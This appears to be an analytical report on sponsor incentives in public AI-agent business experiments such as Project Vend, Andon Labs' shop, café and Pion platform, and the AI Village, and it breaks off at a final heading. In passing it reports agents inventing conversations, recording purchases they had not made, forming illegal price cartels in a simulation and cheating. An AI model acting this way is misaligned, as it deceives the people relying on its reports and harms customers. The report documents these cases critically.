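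Some of these costs can fairly be left out. Engineers would not have to rebuild the research prototype for every new shop, and a company with thousands of machines could spread the development cost thinly across them. The agent's instructions also show that the designers had at least considered charging it for labour, so the chart may include some labour costs. Anthropic's published evidence supports the claim that by the autumn of 2025 the agents were usually selling goods for more than they had paid for them. That is a real improvement on phase one, but it doesn't establish that the shop could have covered all its costs.

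Andon Labs has since made bolder claims. Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that within six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could now do much better. He may be right about a vending machine, but he gave no figures, and his company benefits if people believe him. The same article describes a trial in which another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, bought supplies for a *Fortune* conference. Vendo had to handle dozens of requests at once. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made, then ordered everything the night before the conference.

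Agents' businesses have done worse when they had to cover more of their own costs. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, reports that the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, but that Andon Market and the Stockholm café were both still losing money in September 2026. Rent and wages were among the reasons. The comparison suggests that free space and uncounted labour could make a large difference, though it does not show that the fridge's profits were false, because a staffed shop is a harder business to run. Andon Labs has also shown that publishing basic results is feasible by listing the sales and losses of individual businesses on its page for Make Me a Million-Bench, including one with four sales and a loss of $177.

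### Middle managers on the horizon

Anthropic forecast that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon." It argued that many of Claudius's mistakes looked fixable with better prompts and tools, and that models were also improving quickly for other reasons. It also argued that an AI would not have to be perfect for companies to adopt it, only competitive with human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

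Later results supported the first step fairly well. Anthropic published it in June 2025, added tools and procedures, and by the autumn the shop was doing better. If Anthropic had only wanted to excuse a bad result, it would not have had to try again and report what happened.

It remains unclear which change raised profits. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not cleanly separated, because it and Andon Labs kept altering the set-up throughout. They also switched models twice, so the rise could have come from a better Claude, better tools or both. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would raise profits even if Claudius had not improved. To separate these causes, someone would have to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones, preferably with customers new to both. The *Wall Street Journal* staff tried both set-ups,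 but this was not a controlled comparison because they were trying to break them.

The missing costs weaken the last step most. To support the claim "competitive at a lower cost", Anthropic would need a human manager for comparison and a full set of costs, and it provides neither. Nobody ran the same fridge with a person in charge, so even complete accounts would not have shown whether Claudius was good value.

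A middle manager mostly directs other people's work and answers to someone above. Claudius did a little of this when it told Andon Labs' staff what to stock. In phase two, an agent called Seymour Cash had the most managerial job, and Anthropic found that it had not helped much and might have been a hindrance. Backlund says that newer models divide the work more sensibly, with the CEO agent taking on new projects while Claudius handles daily requests. That is one founder's impression, though it fits what one would expect as models improve.

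"Plausibly on the horizon" is also a very easy prediction to defend, because it has no date or measure of success. It has already come true in the weak sense that an AI agent, Luna, manages human staff at Andon Market. Project Vend provides little evidence for or against the stronger claim that companies will find AI managers worth paying for.

The absence of a rival's model is a smaller problem, because Anthropic's forecast was about AI in general and did not require Claude to be better than other companies' models. It would matter to a customer choosing between products, who could not tell from the Project Vend reports alone how Claude ranked. Andon Labs does compare models in its simulated shop. On one 2026 leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, against $11,182 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

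### What medicine has found about sponsored results

All these gaps leave room for a sponsor's interests to affect a report. Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades through the funding effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can compare trials by sponsor because most trial reports declare their funding, and that they can sometimes combine the results because trials in one area are often similar enough.

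The best-known summary comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) gathered 75 papers that compared sponsored studies with others, covering more than 8,000 trials in total. Two people assessed each paper, and the team combined the findings as risk ratios, where 1 would mean that sponsored and other studies reached a given outcome equally often.

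Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had a favourable result, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Their conclusions matched their own results less often, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), though only six papers had examined this.

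The standard checklists for bias do not detect whatever skews the results of company-sponsored trials. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting all the planned outcomes. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment.

Lundh and colleagues rated their evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. For harms, the ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect could go in either direction. They could not combine the 19 papers that measured the size of the benefits, and their search ended in 2015. They wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, which a comparison of existing studies cannot prove.

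The link between industry sponsorship and positive results also doesn't appear in every study. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a review of surgical trials, lists 11 earlier studies of surgery. Five found the link, and six did not, including the only two that had searched for trials systematically.

More recent figures are still consistent with a funding effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded entirely by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The comparison by authorship is closer to Anthropic's situation. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with at least one industry author and 79% of the rest. These are associations too, and they come from highly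 cited trials, which are more likely than most to report favourable results.

None of this proves that a particular report is biased. A risk ratio describes a large group of studies, and many sponsored trials with favourable results are correct. Even in medicine, researchers sometimes lack the evidence to measure a sponsor's influence. *Negative pressure wound therapy* examines a treatment that applies suction to wounds. One manufacturer had sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials, and the paper found the available data insufficient for any definite conclusion about the effect of sponsorship. If developers and their suppliers run most agent shops, researchers will have the same trouble finding independent ones to compare.

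### How a sponsor could have shaped the reports

Medical research is more useful here as a guide to where to look for sponsor influence. *Negative pressure wound therapy* lists several ways critics think sponsors influence the literature: unsuitable comparisons, selective analysis, overly favorable conclusions about the product, and restrictions on publishing or sharing data.

The conclusions are the easiest part of Project Vend to check, because Anthropic published the results alongside them. In phase one, the shop lost money, yet the report was hopeful about AI managers. This looks like the mismatch between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found more often in sponsored research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's financial interest caused the optimism. People who work on AI tend to expect rapid progress whether or not they own shares in the company, and the improvement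 in phase two suggests that some of the optimism was justified. A fairer test would be to give the phase one logs, with the model's name hidden, to several qualified people with no stake in Anthropic and see what they concluded.

Anthropic could also have reported selectively, and without the logs outsiders can't tell how typical the published episodes are. Gideon Lewis-Kraus of *The New Yorker* visited the shop and, according to Futurism's *Bot Business Owner*, found a mouldering bag of potatoes in the fridge. Anthropic left this out of both its reports, but such a small omission is poor evidence of a cover-up, especially given everything Anthropic did include.

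Unsuitable comparisons would have been a subtler way to make the results look good. With no rival model or human manager to compare against, the shop's later performance could only be compared with its earlier performance, which was so bad that almost any change would look like progress. Timing could have helped too. A drug company is expected to fix its plan before a trial starts, whereas Anthropic and Andon Labs could keep adjusting the shop and write it up once it was doing well. They were open about the adjustments, and the project's purpose was to improve the shop. No public evidence shows that they timed the report to coincide with good results.

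There is no sign of restrictions on publishing Project Vend, but the terms are private, so restrictions could exist without any public sign of them. Anthropic had received earlier work from Andon Labs that never became public. However, tests of dangerous capabilities can stay private for good security reasons, so that earlier work is only weak evidence of restrictions on a project about a snack shop.

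The best argument against a strong sponsorship effect is that Anthropic released so much embarrassing material. Its first report described how Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, claimed to have visited the Simpsons' home address to sign a contract, and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. The second described how the agents were ready to sign an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 law, and how Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. A company that wanted only to sell Claude as a business manager would have cut most of this.

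Admitting to funny mistakes does a company little harm and may even help it, so Anthropic's less entertaining admissions are better evidence of candour. It wrote that Claude's training to be helpful was probably behind many of the bad decisions, which is a criticism of the product rather than the experiment. It reported the refunds and store credits that undercut the good news about discounts. It also conceded how much human help the agents needed, which weakens their main selling point, autonomy. By contrast, a year later *Fortune* presented the machine's premise as a business run "with no human input".

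Some omissions may not reflect anyone's interests. Backlund told Latent Space that the team skims the logs a bit, has models read some of the material, and is probably missing things. The founders also remember some events differently from Anthropic's report. When a vote to name the CEO agent went wrong and Claudius declared a human employee the new chief executive, Anthropic says the project's overseers had to wrest control back, while Petersson remembers the man resigning the next day. The discrepancy is trivial, and the Slack messages would probably settle it.

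## How evaluation startups make money and what publicity is worth to them

Anthropic could treat Project Vend as a side project because it had a model to sell. Andon Labs has no model, so it needs another source of money. A startup that tests agents has about four options. It can build custom tests for AI developers or sell them data or training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and receives a score. It can also raise money from investors or turn the software behind its experiments into a product.

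Testing is Andon Labs' best-documented source of revenue. The company's main business is running safety tests for the leading developers before they release new models, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. It also has vending machines at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to the same account. AI Engineer lists some of its other tests, such as turning photographs of an apartment into a floor plan and making robot deliveries around a house. Neither account gives a price.

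Sales of training environments are harder to establish. Vending-Bench could in principle serve as one, because a developer could train an agent to increase its final bank balance. AI Engineer and Sources mention only testing and the company's own businesses, but short profiles of a private company may not list everything it sells.

Little is public about investment in the company beyond the backing of Y Combinator, which funds and advises young companies. Neither Y Combinator nor AI Engineer says how much anyone invested. Emil Fröberg, who founded the company with Lukas Petersson in 2023 as Vectorview, stepped down as chief executive but kept his shares, according to AI Engineer.

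Andon Labs had no obvious product for the wider public until September 2026, when it offered outsiders the software that runs its own businesses.

### A customer before a product

Petersson's essay *AI Safety as a YC Startup* describes how the company got started. He apparently wrote it before the shops existed, since he uses GPT-4 as his example of current AI. The founders' first idea failed. Three weeks after changing course they had revenue, which he says made it easy to raise money. They still had not settled on a product, but they had found "a really cool customer" through contacts in the AI safety community. Other Y Combinator companies then led them to a second big customer.

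He sells mainly to researchers, and says that customers in AI safety are often researchers or government employees. Because there are few such customers, he recommends following Y Combinator's standard advice to "charge more". He argues that buyers will haggle before they leave, and that with so little competition, "if they walk away, they have no alternative".

Andon Labs has only a handful of customers and a lot to lose if one leaves, but it has sometimes criticised them publicly. Petersson told Sources that Anthropic's Claude models had formed illegal price cartels in Andon Labs's simulated vending business. He said Anthropic cared about the finding and wanted to fix the problem. As far as anyone can tell, Anthropic has remained a customer.

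In Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs*, the company tells applicants that its Vending-Bench paper "got almost a million views". It doesn't say who counted the views or where, and a view often means only that something appeared on a screen. Andon Labs has so few possible buyers that a mass audience should be worth little to it. At $10 per thousand views, an advertising price assumed here for illustration, a million views would cost $10,000, a small sum even for a startup.

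Publicity is worth more to an evaluation startup when it reaches potential customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shared Andon Labs' results for GPT-5.5 on social media to mock Anthropic, according to Sources. A developer whose rivals may use a test score in public has a reason to care about the test, and perhaps to pay for an early look at how its next model will do.

Publicity can also help with hiring. Petersson complains in his essay that AI safety has plenty of researchers and philosophers but few people who build things, and says he learned this from trying to hire them. The job advert offers $5,000 to $6,000 a month for a senior post in San Francisco or Stockholm, which is modest by San Francisco standards. It also offers "a front row seat to the frontiers of AI" through the company's work with AI labs. Some engineers may accept a lower salary partly for that access.

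Petersson also makes a moral argument for seeking influence, which he writes as "Impact = Magnitude * Direction". Magnitude is how much effect the work has, and direction is whether that effect is good or harmful. He thinks some people worry so much about direction that they never achieve anything large. But because the two terms are multiplied, a harmful project does more harm as it grows. Petersson recognizes this danger. For example, he notes that a company that wants to grow may have to give votes to investors who put profit first.

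### From the vending machine to Pion

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 and its Stockholm café eight days later. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude, and the café's agent, Mona, on Google's Gemini. In its launch post for the shop, excerpted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, the company explained that vending machines had become "too easy" for the best models.

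Moving to a harder test makes sense as research, because a test that every good model passes can't tell them apart. It also makes commercial sense, because an evaluator needs harder tests to sell as models improve, and journalists who have already written about a vending machine need something new to cover. The founders could have chosen this step for either reason.

In June, Petersson told executives at a *Fortune* conference to build a "shadow copy" of their company, let an AI run it alongside the real one, and see where it failed. These executives might buy software for such a trial. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson guessed that AI could already take over whole vending machine businesses, and could take over a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five.

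In mid-September, Andon Labs released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, banking, a web browser and secure computers, so that a customer can hand over an existing business or start a new one. The company said it wanted to make possible "many more real-world experiments across many more domains" than it could run itself (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Outsiders would supply the businesses and presumably bear the losses, while Andon Labs learned from what their agents did. It is unclear whether anyone pays for Pion yet.

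Pion could change what Andon Labs stands to gain from its tests. A testing company gets paid whether a model passes or fails, and an alarming failure may bring in more work, but a platform company needs agents to do well enough that customers stay. If Andon Labs charges for Pion, it will be judging whether models are fit to run businesses while selling a product that is only useful if they are. That would be a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, even if it never altered a result.

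According to technews's summary of its post on Pion, Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that someone must build strong automatic monitoring first. The technews writer sees Pion more as a tool for observing agents than as a service, but thinks the release may have come a little early and the proposed safeguards are rather abstract.

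Other companies sell much the same idea without the research. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* describes a startup that offers to create a company from one prompt, with an agent that "maximizes revenues while trying to avoid bankruptcy with no human intervention". Y Combinator lists both NanoCorp and Andon Labs, so it stands to gain if either approach catches on. Related products are attracting larger sums. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the startup Skan AI has raised $63 million to watch how office staff work and build agents that copy them.

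Success rates for platforms of this kind can be hard to interpret. Suppose a startup reported that two of seven businesses on its software had earned revenue, but not how much. A business that sold one $5 download would count the same as one that sold $50,000 of software. Even if the seven were a random sample of the product's users, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share with revenue would run from about 8% to 64%. The dollar figures that Andon Labs publishes for its own businesses are more useful.

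### What the shop cost

The founders put $100,000 in a bank account for the AI agent, Luna, and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The rent comes to $270,000 over the three years, 2.7 times the agent's budget.

After about four months of trading, just under $62,000 of the budget remained. Drawing on a report in *Der Spiegel*, Schäfer adds in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop had sold some 800 products for about $25,000 and had run up about $26,000 in charges for Anthropic's computing. That is an average of about $31 in revenue and $32 in computing charges per product, not counting the cost of the product itself. A reporter from the local news site SFGATE later saw a balance of $60,000 on the shop's screens.

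The account balance fell by $38,000, but the shop cost more than that. If the takings went back into the account, Luna spent about $63,000. Four months' rent and the computing came to $56,000, which would have left $7,000, too little to stock the shop and pay two full-time staff. If the takings went elsewhere, the account covered even less. Either way, Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills from other funds.

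A rough estimate of the full cost is based on the assumptions that one person earning $20 an hour staffed the shop for the 56 hours a week it advertised, and that goods cost half their selling price.

| Item, over about four months | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $30,000 | $7,500 a month (The Star) |
| AI computing | $26,000 | Reported (Schäfer) |
| Wages | $19,000 | Assumed: 56 hours a week for 17 weeks at $20 |
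| Goods sold | $12,500 | Assumed: half of sales |
| Less sales | −$25,000 | Reported (Schäfer) |
| **Net cost** | **$62,500** | |

This leaves out the cost of fitting out the shop, unsold stock, payroll taxes and the time of Andon Labs' engineers, so the real figure is probably higher. It would be lower if Anthropic gave the company a discount on computing.

On the same assumptions, the shop would have needed about six times its actual sales to break even. Even with free computing, it would have needed about four times. Average sales of $6,250 a month did not cover the rent, so a human manager with the same sales would have lost money too. The figures reflect an expensive location and a shortage of customers more than the price of AI. But Luna chose the stock and the prices, and Schäfer gives the example of a book priced at $48 despite a printed price of $25.

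Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the shop "Anthropic-backed", but The Star reports that Andon Labs' founders signed the lease and provided the money. Anthropic supplied the model, and if Andon Labs paid the reported computing charges in full, Anthropic earned slightly more from the shop than the shop took from its customers. Anthropic also bought tests from Andon Labs, so some of its money may have reached the shop indirectly, but that would make it a customer of the shop's owner rather than a backer.

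The founders of Andon Labs seem to have expected the store to lose money, and the company was willing to pay for some benefit other than sales. Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August, The Next Web was reporting that Andon Labs had never expected a profit.

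### What the coverage was worth

Andon Market's website advertises the shop's appearance on the front page of *The New York Times* and its coverage by *USA Today*, NBC News and the television station KRON4. At least 15 news organisations covered the shop between April and September, including Business Insider, *Der Spiegel*, *IEEE Spectrum*, ABC's Good Morning America (*This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, 2026) and Bloomberg (*An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Divided among 15 organisations, the estimated $62,500 comes to about $4,200 each.

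The money may not have been well spent, even though that looks cheap. A front-page news story has no market price because nobody can buy one, and the price of an advertisement of the same size is a poor guide to its value, as it was for IBM's chess match. A better approach is to work out how much money the coverage would have to bring in to pay for the shop.

Savings on hiring alone probably would not cover the cost of the shop. If a recruiter charged 20% of a year's pay, a rate also assumed here for illustration, filling the advertised post would cost $12,000 to $14,400. The shop would have to attract about five recruits whom Andon Labs would otherwise have needed a recruiter to find. That is a lot for a company whose Y Combinator profile lists a team of ten.

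The shop's publicity may well have paid for itself, but there is no public evidence that it did. A single testing contract or a somewhat better deal with investors could easily cover the shop's cost. But Andon Labs' contract prices are private, and the company already had big customers and a famous vending machine before it opened the shop. Only Andon Labs, its customers and its investors could know how much extra business the shop brought in.

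Some of the coverage was also unkind. SFGATE's reporter found nobody else in the shop and nothing useful on sale. Such a review probably hurts Andon Labs less than it would an ordinary retailer, since The Next Web calls it "a company whose product is watching agents fail". Bad reviews may hurt it more from now on, because business owners considering Pion will want to see an agent succeed.

### The café that boomed

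PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on 15 May. Three days earlier, Landymore's headline was that the agent was "inexorably" driving the same café out of business. Both articles described nearly the same figures. PYMNTS reported takings of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks. An Associated Press report in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *The barista is human* (2026), put sales at more than $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000.

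Neither headline fits the evidence well. PYMNTS counted what customers paid but ignored what the café spent, and two weeks of sales driven by curiosity can't establish a boom. Landymore treated the shrinking budget as a sign of collapse, although the Associated Press said that much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. PYMNTS mentions a $13,000 deposit among Mona's first tasks. If the deposit came out of the budget, it accounts for most of the drop, and tenants normally get a deposit back.

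More than a quarter of the early takings may have come from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 free coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months. PYMNTS reported both deals but did not say whether the 44,000 kronor in early takings includes them. The startup was buying publicity, which the café could sell because journalists were visiting it. An unknown café with the same menu might not have found a buyer for the naming rights.

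The café's early business did not last. In May, Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026) estimated 50 to 80 visitors a day, many of them there out of curiosity. By November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) was reporting fewer than ten purchases on most days. Visitors can outnumber purchases because a group may buy one round and some people only look, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On many days, running Mona's model cost at least as much as the café took in.

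According to technews, Andon Labs acknowledged the losses at both sites in its September post on Pion and predicted that better models would eventually make the sites profitable. The company also displayed the early results publicly, with screens in the café and the San Francisco shop showing revenue and the remaining balance. The false impression of a boom appears to have come from an editor's headline, not from anything Andon Labs published. The body of the PYMNTS article also describes Mona's mistakes, including 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

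### A marketing tool or a public lesson

Barmann sees the shop as a marketing tool, but the founders say they want to find out what happens when an AI manages people, before the practice becomes widespread. Axel Backlund told ABC that the company wants to understand how models behave in situations "that we think will happen a lot in the future". The Star reports that the founders called the shop a "controlled experiment". "Controlled" must refer to their supervision, because there is no comparable shop with a human manager.

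Petersson told Sources that most people think of AI as chatbots, and that he wants to "point to a thing in the real world" that is plainly more than that. Changing the public's mind this way requires publicity, and the same front-page story can both warn readers about AI managers and advertise the company that built one. So we can't tell from the amount of publicity which purpose came first.

Andon Labs' openness is better evidence that it wanted people to learn something. Schäfer notes that it publishes the shop's finances, the models it uses and the instructions it gives them. An ordinary advertiser probably wouldn't display its losses in the shop. But Andon Labs earns money by finding out how agents fail, so being open about failure hurts it less than it would hurt most businesses.

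Claims about the agent's independence deserve more suspicion, because independence is what Pion sells. Andon Market's blog post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice to answer people who thought the shop was a stunt, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. But The Next Web observed in August that every important decision so far had followed a human prompt. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". These accounts could be largely consistent if Luna makes many small decisions while people prompt the large ones.

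The checkout is the clearest example of how wanting an audience changed the experiment. Customers have to pick up a telephone and talk to Luna before they can pay. According to Sources, the company has no technical need for this and does it because it wants people to experience buying from an AI. When SFGATE's reporter tried to buy a can of soda, he or she had to explain to Luna that it was not a lollipop, while the clerk stood by, unable to sell it.

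The Next Web reports that Luna was offline when two psychiatrists from a Boston hospital visited in June, and that the clerk had no authority to take their money. They spent about two weeks emailing the agent about payment for some mugs, which arrived broken.

A shop trying only to make a profit would let its staff use the till. Having customers talk to Luna by telephone instead probably loses some sales, but the novelty brings in some people who would otherwise walk past. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the shop's losses are a poor measure of how well an AI can run an ordinary store. Andon Labs could find out by letting the staff take payments every other week for a few months and comparing sales.

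## Nonprofit experimenters: grants and dependence on developers for model access

A nonprofit that tests agents has no model to sell or shop to promote, so it should find it easier than Anthropic or Andon Labs to publish bad results. But it has to persuade donors that its work matters, and it relies on developers for access to the models it evaluates.

The AI Village, which the charity Sage runs through its explainer website AI Digest, depends on grants and on developers for access to their models. At first, four agents worked for about two hours a day while anyone could watch live, and until August 2025 viewers could also join the agents' group chat. According to Binksmith, viewers helped the agents, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them, until the staff closed the chat to see what the agents would do unaided.

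The staff add new models as the leading developers release them. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich (2026) counted 27 agents working eight hours a day. Their goals had included opening merchandise stores, reducing global poverty and giving each other therapy. Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer, but has also written a guest post for its blog.

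### Who pays for the Village

Sage's best-known grant came before the Village. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $550,000 for AI Digest to make public explainers and demos of what AI can do. Good Ventures' *Sage — AI Explainers* (2024) dates the award to May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says he suggested the Village to Sage that August, so Open Philanthropy can't have commissioned it.

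In 2025 Sage asked donors to fund another year and proposed three possible budgets in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*.

| | Continuation | Growth | Ambitious growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $0.8 million | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | 2.75 | 4.75 | 6.75 |
| Running AI models | $50,000 | $70,000 | $90,000 |
| Marketing | $10,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

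The largest budget is nearly three times the smallest, but marketing grows tenfold between them and overtakes the cost of running the models. That is a reasonable plan for a group that aims to inform people, but it also means that an experiment nobody watches is of limited use to Sage, even if the staff learn a lot from it.

Open Philanthropy's grant investigator had tentatively indicated that it might fund the smallest budget in full, or all but $100,000 to $200,000 of it. Either way, a single grant-maker would have covered at least three-quarters of that budget. The Foresight Institute, another nonprofit, expected to give $100,000 for the Village. Erik Jenner gave $25,000, Thomas Larsen gave $10,000, and Joel Becker gave $71,700 from a budget he could allocate through the funding site Manifund.

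At the end of May 2025, Sage had enough money to last until about February 2026. The Village kept running and growing after that, so Sage must have received more money or made what it had last longer. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a later grant to Sage of $170,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Sage had already received $20,000 of it. The grant was for general support, so Sage could decide how to spend it.

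### Kokotajlo's pitch and the objection to it

Kokotajlo gave $100,000. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over the work of improving AI, and he advises the Village. In a post explaining the gift, he admitted he was a bit biased, since the project was largely his idea. He guessed that AI safety funders should be spending about $4 million a year on it, five times Sage's smallest budget. He later explained that this was 4% of the roughly $100 million he had in mind for the whole field.

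His main argument was that the Village could show progress in agents the way a series of pictures shows it for the image generator Midjourney. Lining up the pictures that successive versions drew from the same prompt makes the progress immediately visible, which sales figures and benchmark scores do not. He estimated that running four agents around the clock would cost $400,000 a year, and he expected his gift to raise the running time from two hours a day to about eight. The Village reached eight hours in July 2026, by which time it had more than 15 agents.

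Some readers who replied to the post thought the money would do harm. Developers can use a test that reveals where agents fail to decide what to fix, and if the test is easy to repeat, they can keep adjusting a model until it passes. One reader pointed to ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that helped start the deep learning boom. Another expected a successful Village to inspire imitators who cared less about safety. Others would have spent the money on testing whether models behave well, or on campaigning for a slowdown.

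Kokotajlo had already said that if the Village turned out to be harmful, it would mainly be by helping developers. He replied to the critic that the same complaint applies to almost any serious evaluator, including METR, a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced agents can do. He hoped that a better-informed public would demand more caution, and asked whether he should instead suppress information about AI's abilities. The critic answered that sharing a finding is different from building a tool that lets companies easily measure their progress again and again.

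The Village as it actually runs looks fairly harmless on that point. Its goals usually change every week, the agents rarely get an automatic score, and nobody can rerun a week under the same conditions. A larger, more standardised version would be more useful to developers. The transcripts the staff released in 2026 might also help developers a little, although these companies have plenty of records from their own products.

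The fear of careless imitators is harder to assess. Many companies have since run agents in public, but at least one, Andon Labs, developed its shops from its own simulation, and its founders don't credit the Village. The Village also wasn't always a careful model to copy. Willison (2026) recalls that its agents angered the programmer Rob Pike with unsolicited thank-you emails.

### What donors want to see

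Open Philanthropy made its grant under a programme on the potential risks of advanced AI. Sage told donors that it hoped to improve the decisions of governments and AI companies, mainly by informing the educated public and policy professionals. Its long-term goal was to be a trusted guide during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up its own development. A donor who doubted that progress would be fast or that the stakes were high would have less reason to fund that goal.

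AI Digest's principles include "viscerality", showing people what AI does instead of telling them, and "informativeness", leaving readers with accurate beliefs that help them predict AI's effects. These can conflict, because a vivid episode may be unusual and a typical week, in which an agent writes documents nobody reads, makes a dull demonstration.

The way Sage judges its success could add to the problem. Since it can't easily trace its effect on policy, it collects anecdotes about influential people using its material. Britain's civil service used two of its explainers in training, and a think tank's panel showed congressional staff a video about the Village. Sage says it tries not to get distracted by page views, but an official is probably more likely to reuse a chart of rapid progress than a careful account of why the evidence is unclear. That gives Sage an incentive to favour striking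 material, though that alone doesn't show it has done so.

The donors wanted different things. Becker described the Village as one of the most interesting "science (not comms!!!)" projects in AI, but complained that its sample was tiny and that he didn't know how far to trust the set-up. Jenner hoped it would reveal differences in the models' personalities. Tekofsky also gives a scientific rationale in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, arguing that benchmarks don't show what an agent will do with a computer, internet access and an open-ended goal.

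Becker publicly asked Sage to spend his money on the Village rather than on AI Digest's explainers, but left the final decision to the staff. A donor's preference can affect which project gets done, but influencing that choice is very different from asking for a particular result.

Some pressure to emphasise danger is also on record, but it came from readers. One asked the staff to choose less cute goals and highlight darker behaviour such as cheating. Someone who briefs policymakers said frightening demonstrations would work better than the Village. The staff replied that they had reported a case of cheating, that the agents had mostly been cooperative and clumsy, and that the project was not meant as advocacy. They were open to trying goals that might bring out worse behaviour. This is a fair way to test for such behaviour if they also report the goals that don't produce it.

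The search for danger is more visible in the research the Village invites from others. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, has offered places to people who want to work with the Village's data and equipment. MATS's *AI Village* suggests projects such as looking for signs of deception in the transcripts and designing a trial that "shows" one agent leading another astray. It also suggests a trial in which several models "are shown to perform better" together than alone.

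These are sketches to attract applicants, and a good supervisor would tighten them. Still, two of them name the result before anyone has run the trial. Deception is worth looking for, but a motivated researcher will nearly always find something that resembles it in thousands of hours of transcripts. Defining deception in advance and reporting how often it occurred would provide much better evidence than collecting the worst examples.

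### Two charity fundraisers

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. Over 30 days in 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Village's *Season 1 Recap*. In 2026 the staff repeated the exercise with newer models and a similar number of hours, and the agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total.

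*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop in donations mainly to the audience. Most of the money in 2025 had come from people watching the agents. In 2026 fewer people were keen to follow the agents, viewers could no longer chat with them or help them, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AIs, having just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus had written all but 190 of the 187,460 comments.

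The rule that staff must approve any first contact with a real person may also have reduced the donations the agents raised, if it was already in force. That loss would have been justified, but it would make the two totals harder to compare.

Tekofsky answers "Obviously not!" to the question of whether the AI of 2025 was better at fundraising, and argues that the newer agents performed more impressively, since they made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. The totals don't settle the matter, because they are so small that one generous viewer could have reversed the result. But the 2026 agents spent most of their effort on other AIs, which had no money to give. This was a serious flaw in their fundraising, and it can't be attributed to the audience.

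Sage's interpretation resembles Anthropic's account of the first phase of Project Vend. In both cases the agents did poorly, and the organisers blamed much of this on the circumstances and remained confident about what the models could do. Sage sells no model, so a commercial motive can't explain its optimism. This weakens the case that Anthropic was optimistic because it sells models, since people who expect rapid progress may interpret a disappointing result this way whoever pays them.

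A developer launching a new model would probably not have led with the fundraising totals. It could have shown the video and the websites and left the $510 for a later paragraph. It might well have reported the fundraiser in a research post, though, since Anthropic published its shop's losses. Sage's headline was candid, but Sage also had its own reason to choose it, because the paradox of "More capable AI, less money raised" makes people want to read on.

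### Depending on the companies under test

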